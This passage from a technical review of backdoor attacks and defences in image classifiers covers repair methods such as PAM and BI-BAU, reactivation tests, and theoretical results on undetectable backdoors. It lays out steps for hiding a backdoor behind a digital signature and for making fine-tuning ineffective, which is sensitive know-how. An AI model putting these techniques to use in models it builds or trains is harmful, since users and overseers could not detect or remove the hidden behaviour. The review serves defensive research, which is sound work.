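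Abad and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor region is so large that different searches converge on it. But in one place they define the region as all features that the network assigns to the target class. A clean network also has such a region, which contains the features of real aeroplanes.

The search may measure something other than the backdoor, because its success rate can be low even when the backdoor still works. With changes of about 3%, the plain search succeeded on only 22.34% of pictures when the CIFAR-10 model had an intact Input-Aware backdoor, compared with more than 96% for the three other attacks.

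Without the control, the experiment shows only that an attacker who has the repaired model's weights can still force the target label on most pictures. This is a real weakness, but ordinary classifiers may be just as vulnerable, and the attack needs a separate computation for each picture, whereas BadNets needs only a sticker. If the same search reached 30% on clean models, that would be good evidence that the backdoor had survived. A result of 95% would mean that the models repaired by NAD and BAN were harder to fool than clean ones. Abad and colleagues suggest looking for a single alternative trigger that works across pictures and models, which would be better evidence if clean models were tested too.

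### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed a repair to pass their retraining test. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) starts from triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed and trains on pictures that carry them, with correct labels, together with clean pictures. The difference lies in where it computes the gradient. With W₀ for the backdoored weights and W for the current ones, each step is

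W ← W − η·∇L(W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)

where L is the loss and η the learning rate. Before each step, PAM looks back a distance ρ toward the backdoored network, where the trigger still works to some extent, and uses the gradient from there. The loss at that point remains high after the current network has stopped responding to the trigger, so training continues and carries the weights further away.

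On the four CIFAR-10 attacks above, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after retraining. The ASR for BTI-DBF, which uses the same reconstructed triggers, rose from 1.5% to 92%. PAM also resisted retraining on CIFAR-100, where ASR was 0.95% afterward, and a little less well on TinyImageNet, where it was 7.48% (14.26% for SSBA). Clean accuracy (CA) fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on TinyImageNet.

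Min and colleagues chose a separate value of ρ for each attack on CIFAR-10, just as β was set for NAD. For practical use, they recommend choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%. They found that results changed little once ρ was above 0.3.

### BI-BAU and complete unlearning

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, begin with a definition. They treat the model's history as three tasks learned in sequence: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. Unlearning is complete if the final model f_u gives the same outputs as the model f_c that learned only the clean task:

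f_u(x) = f_c(x) for clean pictures and for triggered pictures

This definition is stricter than a low ASR because the repaired model must also give triggered pictures the label a clean model would give them. However, it still concerns only outputs on particular pictures. A model could satisfy it and still relearn the backdoor quickly, so the retraining test adds information.

Let θ₀ be the starting weights, θ_c the weights after learning the clean task, and θ_b the weights after then learning the backdoor. A simplified, linear model of training implies that the gradients of the unlearning task should be parallel to θ_b − θ_c, the change that planted the backdoor, and orthogonal to θ_c − θ₀, the change that taught the clean task. Ideal unlearning would therefore reverse the backdoor's change to the weights, which TBAR approximates by subtracting the backdoor's task vector.

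The repair method, BI-BAU, works without access to triggered images or θ_c, so it approximates both. It computes perturbations that make the backdoored model misclassify an image while keeping the main content recognisable, and favours those that push the features in the presumed direction of the backdoor. It then trains the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. One penalty limits changes to weights that matter for clean images, and another encourages changes to weights that matter for perturbed ones.

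An experiment with four attacks supports the alignment half of the condition. Ordinary training on perturbed pictures left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5.32%, but retraining raised it to 65.67%. With the terms that align the unlearning with the backdoor, the ASR after retraining was only 6.82%, but clean accuracy (CA) fell from 85.12% to 80.82%. Adding the terms that protect the clean task brought CA back up to 84.16%, and the ASR after retraining was 5.50%.

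The main comparison covers ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and uses both of the tests from Min and colleagues:

| Repair | CA | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining | ASR with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | – | – |
| Real triggers, correct labels | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% | 44.99% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |
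| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% |
| BI-BAU, target class known | 83.57% | 3.97% | 16.74% | 6.53% |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |

BI-BAU works nearly as well as the repair that uses real triggers, even though it uses none. However, in the version for an unknown target, retraining brought some backdoors back, raising the ASR to 33.77% for SIG, the attack with faint stripes, and to 20.92% for Narcissus. In both attacks, the backdoor overlaps heavily with features of the target class, so no direction is parallel to one and orthogonal to the other.

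On a vision transformer, the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining averaged 18% to 19%, but the results for each attack depended on whether BI-BAU knew the target class. The ASR for BadNets was 54.98% when BI-BAU did not know the class and 0.76% when it did. For Input-Aware, it was 10.38% without that knowledge and 47.70% with it.

BI-BAU also lowered clean accuracy by about six points on average. Zhu, Wei and colleagues built attacks against their own method that train the backdoor's features to resemble those of the target class. After retraining, the attack success rate was 7.70%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. They acknowledge that an attacker who entangled the two sets of features even more closely might defeat the method.

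Even the repair with real triggers failed once, on Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. Retraining raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 2.60% to 70.80%. Either training on the real trigger doesn't always remove a backdoor, or two poisoned pictures are enough to teach almost any network the Refool backdoor. The table doesn't include a network that never had a backdoor, so either explanation is possible.

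The two groups' retraining results also disagree. For BadNets after ANP, Min and colleagues measured an ASR of 100%, while Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured 3.60%. For BadNets after PAM, the figures were 3.90% and 58.10%, respectively. The groups used different backdoored networks and apparently different retraining data. Min and colleagues mixed in clean pictures amounting to 2% of the training set, while Zhu, Wei and colleagues report 0.02%, or ten pictures, though this may be a misprint. The result of a reactivation test may therefore depend as much on the details of the test as on the repair.

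The different kinds of test also disagree. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report the BEC, rescaled so that a clean model should score 0.5 and the backdoored one 0.73. For BadNets, networks repaired with ANP scored 0.62, which suggests that much of the backdoor remained, yet their ASR after retraining was only 3.60%. Networks repaired with SAU scored 0.17, below the score expected of a clean model, but retraining brought their ASR back up to 96.90%.

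## What theory proves about detection and removal

A proof can cover every trigger and every attempt to revive a backdoor, while a reactivation test can show only that one attempt failed. But a proof applies only to models and data that meet its assumptions, and few of the assumptions below hold for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs.

### Hiding a backdoor behind a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a model for others can add a backdoor that the model's users cannot find. In the paper's example, a bank buys a classifier for loan applications. The seller can charge applicants to change a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the classifier approves the loan.

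The construction uses a digital signature, a cryptographic tool with two keys. Whoever holds the secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. Applied to pictures, the attack would work like this:

1. The attacker generates the two keys and keeps the secret one.
2. The attacker treats each picture as a message plus some spare bits, for example the lowest bits of certain pixel values, where changes are invisible.
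3. The attacker adds a small circuit to the model that uses the public key to check whether the spare bits are a valid signature of the rest. Ordinary pictures practically never pass this check, so the model classifies them as before.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of a picture and writes the signature into the spare bits. The circuit then replaces the model's answer with the attacker's.

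Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The original and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature. No efficient trigger inversion method can therefore succeed against this backdoor. Seeing many triggered pictures doesn't help in making a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

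The backdoor is undetectable only to someone limited to sending the model inputs and reading its answers. Someone who examines the weights may recognise the circuit that checks the signature, and could then cut it out even though they couldn't trigger the backdoor.

Fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that its outputs stay the same but the gradient of every loss is zero. Gradient descent then leaves all the weights unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover pruning or resetting layers, and a defender would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

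The signature construction works for any classifier, including a large image model, if the attacker can add the signature-checking circuit. But it suits digital files better than photographs of real objects, since camera noise or JPEG compression could change the spare bits and invalidate the signature. Error-correcting codes could make the construction less fragile. The attacks in most experiments, such as BadNets and WaNet, don't use signatures, so the theorem doesn't explain why detectors sometimes miss them.

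### Hiding a backdoor from someone who sees the weights

A stronger kind of undetectability requires that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. One of them, Random Fourier Features, computes

f(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

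Training draws the vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this procedure on the correct data but tampers with the random number generator. The resulting vectors look like ordinary random ones, but adding a secret vector to any input shifts every gᵢ·x by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

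Anyone who could detect this backdoor efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. But anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can easily copy the trigger, by subtracting the two to get the secret vector and adding it to any other input.

This result concerns models very different from current image classifiers. Ordinary training changes all the layers of a ResNet or a vision transformer, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their backdoor could survive such training. The result is also consistent with the success of weight analysis in some TrojAI rounds, which used a different kind of backdoor.

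*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to networks that the seller has obfuscated (rewritten to hide how they work). Obfuscation hides the backdoor, and digital signatures make it non-replicable. But the buyer must be willing to accept an obfuscated network, and ordinary downloaded models aren't obfuscated.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

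A defender may be able to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. One approach is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does and the correct answers vary smoothly. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid this weakness by querying the model at points that may be far from the suspicious input. They compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

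Their simplest backdoor defence applies when the correct answer is a linear function of the input. Suppose it is 2x + 1 for any x between 0 and 10. A model gets this right except between 3.9 and 4.1, where an attacker has made it output 50. The defender wants the answer for x = 4, which should be 9. They pick pairs of random points, ask the model for its answers and extend the straight line through each pair to x = 4:

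| Points | Model's answers | Value of the line at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 13 and 19 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 9 |
| 4.05 and 8 | 50 and 17 | 50.4 |

The median is 9, the correct answer. Each point has a 2% chance of falling in the altered range, so at most 4% of pairs are affected. With five pairs, the median can be wrong only if at least three are affected, which happens less than once in 1,000 attempts. The defender doesn't need to know where the backdoor is, or whether there is one.

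With more than one input variable, the method picks points on a line through the suspicious input so that each point by itself is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. This matters because the attacker can corrupt everything near one chosen input, but can't corrupt a large share of all inputs without visibly lowering the model's accuracy. Points chosen evenly along the line would be near the centre too often, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

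The proof assumes that the correct answers are close to a linear function, that inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region, and that the model is accurate on most of them. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a few labelled examples. The proof assumes nothing else about the model. Its guarantee holds for every input, so it would also cover the alternative triggers that Abad, Franch and colleagues searched for. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

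The method magnifies the model's ordinary errors, though. It guarantees an answer within δ of the correct one only if the model's error on most inputs is below δ/(20n), where n is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so guaranteeing an answer within 0.1 would require errors below 0.0000016. A refined version reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9 if the noise in the correct answers is harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also handle polynomials, but the error grows much faster for them.

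For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees, a defender can produce a whole clean model. These functions are weighted sums of patterns in the input bits, and each weight is substantial. An attacker can't hide such a pattern without making the model inaccurate. The defender therefore uses the suspect model only to identify the patterns, then estimates their weights from clean data. The resulting model is practically independent of the attacker's choices.

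Image classification doesn't have this structure, as far as anyone knows. Whether a picture shows a cat is not a linear function of its pixels, and most points on a line through a photograph are not photographs, so a classifier may be wrong about them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models. The proofs establish that some undetectable backdoors can be removed, but they don't establish whether repairs such as NAD or TBAR remove them.

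### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different task, which is to decide whether a particular input triggers a backdoor. They define it as a game in which the "trigger" is one complete input rather than a pattern that the attacker can add to any picture:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1, from a known class of functions.
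2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to tell which.

The defender can examine the whole function. The trigger must be drawn at random, because an attacker who chose it could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that the attacker chooses the input and the data comes from nature.

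If computation is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. That chance is 1 minus a constant multiple of the VC dimension times ε, or one half, whichever is higher. The defender can achieve it by relearning the function from small samples of the function's outputs.

For example, suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the functions differ on at most one input in 10,000. The defender draws 2,000 random inputs and labels them with the suspect function. The chance that the backdoor changed at least one of these labels is at most 20%. The defender learns a new function from the sample, uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender reports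 a backdoor. This strategy provably succeeds at least about 98.5% of the time.

This fails if the class is rich enough for an attacker to change the answer at x* independently of the answers elsewhere. Other inputs then contain no information about the correct answer at x*.

The learning method in this proof can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defence exists for that class. Some other classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. Defence can also be faster than learning, as it is for decision trees with uniformly random yes-or-no inputs. The defender only needs to check how many branches an input passes through before the tree gives an output.

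Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points and the attacker may change its output on at most one input in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰. With that limit, the original and altered trees must together use at least 40 questions on the trigger. The chance that the original tree uses 20 or more on a random input is below 0.1%, so the altered tree almost certainly uses more than 20. Rejecting any input on which the altered tree uses 20 or more questions therefore catches nearly all triggers.

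Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence is possible for general circuits, which can carry out any computation of limited size. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, flips its output at an input x*, and obfuscates the result. The defender can then do only negligibly better than guessing.

Neural networks can imitate circuits, so no efficient method can protect every possible network in this game. But Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, so the result applies mainly to networks that someone has deliberately obfuscated. The positive result is also hard to apply, because the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least comparable to its number of weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, the guarantee would mean little unless ε were far below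 one in 11 million. Pictures with a BadNets patch may well be that rare in ordinary data, but the game requires typical draws from that data, which such rare pictures are not. No one yet knows whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which are less powerful than general ones.

### When a backdoor is also a feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They support this with examples rather than a theorem. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some ImageNet cat pictures and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" for other pictures with hats. Real cats might wear hats, so the pictures and labels don't prove that anyone tampered with them.

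They also found a trigger in the unaltered ImageNet data, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues found that most types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts, similar to the natural trojans in TrojAI.

Every defence must therefore rely on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, and methods that look for outliers among a network's activations assume that triggered pictures form a separate group. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that early trigger-inversion methods work when they assume the right way of applying the trigger but may fail otherwise.

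Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder for an attacker to avoid, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when the training data include k other examples with it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the output. A successful backdoor has to raise g from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large for some k. They also assume that adding up a separate contribution from each training example predicts the model's output well. Given both assumptions, and a large enough gap between the trigger's strength and that of other features, they prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. In essence, these examples are the group whose members reinforce one another most. Finding that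 group exactly can take too long, so they use an approximate search.

The method was tested in eight backdoor settings with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-9, using 100,000 networks per setting, each trained on a random half of the data. In seven settings, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, where 5% of the data were poisoned, the ROC-AUC was only 0.61. Half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, so the backdoor worked fully and one more poisoned picture made no difference. Training on 30% of the data rather than half raised the ROC-AUC to 0.99. After the most suspicious examples were removed and the network was retrained, accuracy on triggered pictures was 83% to 85% in every setting, compared with 11% to 76% before.

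The images and network are real, so the assumptions are closer to practice than those of the cryptographic results. But the method needs the training data and an enormous amount of computation, so it can't help someone who has only a finished model.

### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, looked for properties that explain why some attacks survive most defences. They observed that a ResNet-18 learns a backdoor within about ten epochs and the ordinary task more slowly, so they model training as two tasks in sequence. Let θ_b be the weights after learning the backdoor and θ_c the weights after then learning the clean task. The backdoor is orthogonal to the clean task if, for every triggered picture x,

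∇f(x; θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b) = 0

In other words, learning the clean task changes the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the output on triggered pictures. If the network's output is approximately linear in its weights, then

f(x; θ_c) ≈ f(x; θ_b) + ∇f(x; θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b) = f(x; θ_b)

so the backdoor survives the clean training. The linear approximation is most plausible for very wide networks. Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound for backdoors that are only partly orthogonal, but its proof needs at least as many training examples as weights, which seems to contradict their assumption of a network with far more weights than examples.

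The experiments measure the angle between the average gradients on clean and triggered pictures. An angle of 90° is exactly orthogonal, and about 70° counts as close enough. Linearity means that a flat boundary can separate triggered inputs from clean ones inside the network. The experiments measure it by adding noise to the input of the neurons most involved in the backdoor and calculating how well a linear regression predicts the change in those neurons' output. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

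They propose that defences work best on backdoors with high orthogonality and linearity, because such backdoors are easier to separate from the ordinary task. This doesn't follow from the theorem, so it needs support from experiments. The theorem predicts that an orthogonal backdoor *survives* training on clean data, which is part of repairs such as Fine-Pruning and NAD. These are some of the experimental results on CIFAR-10. Lira adds faint, computed noise to each picture, and Composite uses a combination of ordinary features as its trigger.

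| Attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR, Fine-Pruning | ASR, NAD | ASR, ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.51% | 0.87% | 3.80% |
| Lira | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.37% | 100.00% | 21.69% |
| Blend | 72.6° | 1.00 | 5.93% | 2.22% | 14.10% |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.08% | 96.47% | 0.88% |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.86% | 1.31% | 1.74% |
| Refool | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.87% | 99.01% | 94.27% |
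| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.27% | 93.89% | 94.90% |

The explanation fits Refool and Composite but not Lira or WaNet. Of the 13 attacks with a measured angle, NAD failed on two of the seven above 70° and two of the six below it, so the angle alone is a poor predictor. NAD's results also depend on the dataset. On GTSRB, it reduced Lira's ASR to 0.02%, but an Instagram-filter backdoor that it had removed on CIFAR-10 kept an ASR of 70.80%.

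Experiments that modify a single attack provide better evidence. An ordinary patch backdoor had an angle of 78.6°, and NAD reduced its ASR to 1.81%. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the patch to pictures from one class, the angle fell to between 47° and 50°, and NAD left an ASR of 11.5% to 43.1%, depending on the classes. A restricted backdoor has to recognise the source class as well as the patch, so it probably shares more of the network with the ordinary task. But training the Blend backdoor to be less confident lowered its angle from 78.6° to 62.6°, and NAD still reduced its ASR to 1.53%.

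There is less evidence on linearity. Weight analysis had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for patch attacks, 0.84 for Blend and 0.62 for WaNet. The attacks' linearity scores were 0.99, 1.00 and 0.82, respectively. WaNet was the least linear and the hardest to detect, but three attacks are too few to establish a pattern.

In 2026, Zhu, Wei and colleagues used this framework to derive the condition for complete unlearning on which BI-BAU is based. They also argue that PAM is limited against attacks with low orthogonality or linearity, because it relies on BTI-DBF to reconstruct the triggers, and BTI-DBF may fail to do so. A defender can't easily tell in advance whether a backdoor has low orthogonality or linearity, since measuring either property requires images containing the trigger.
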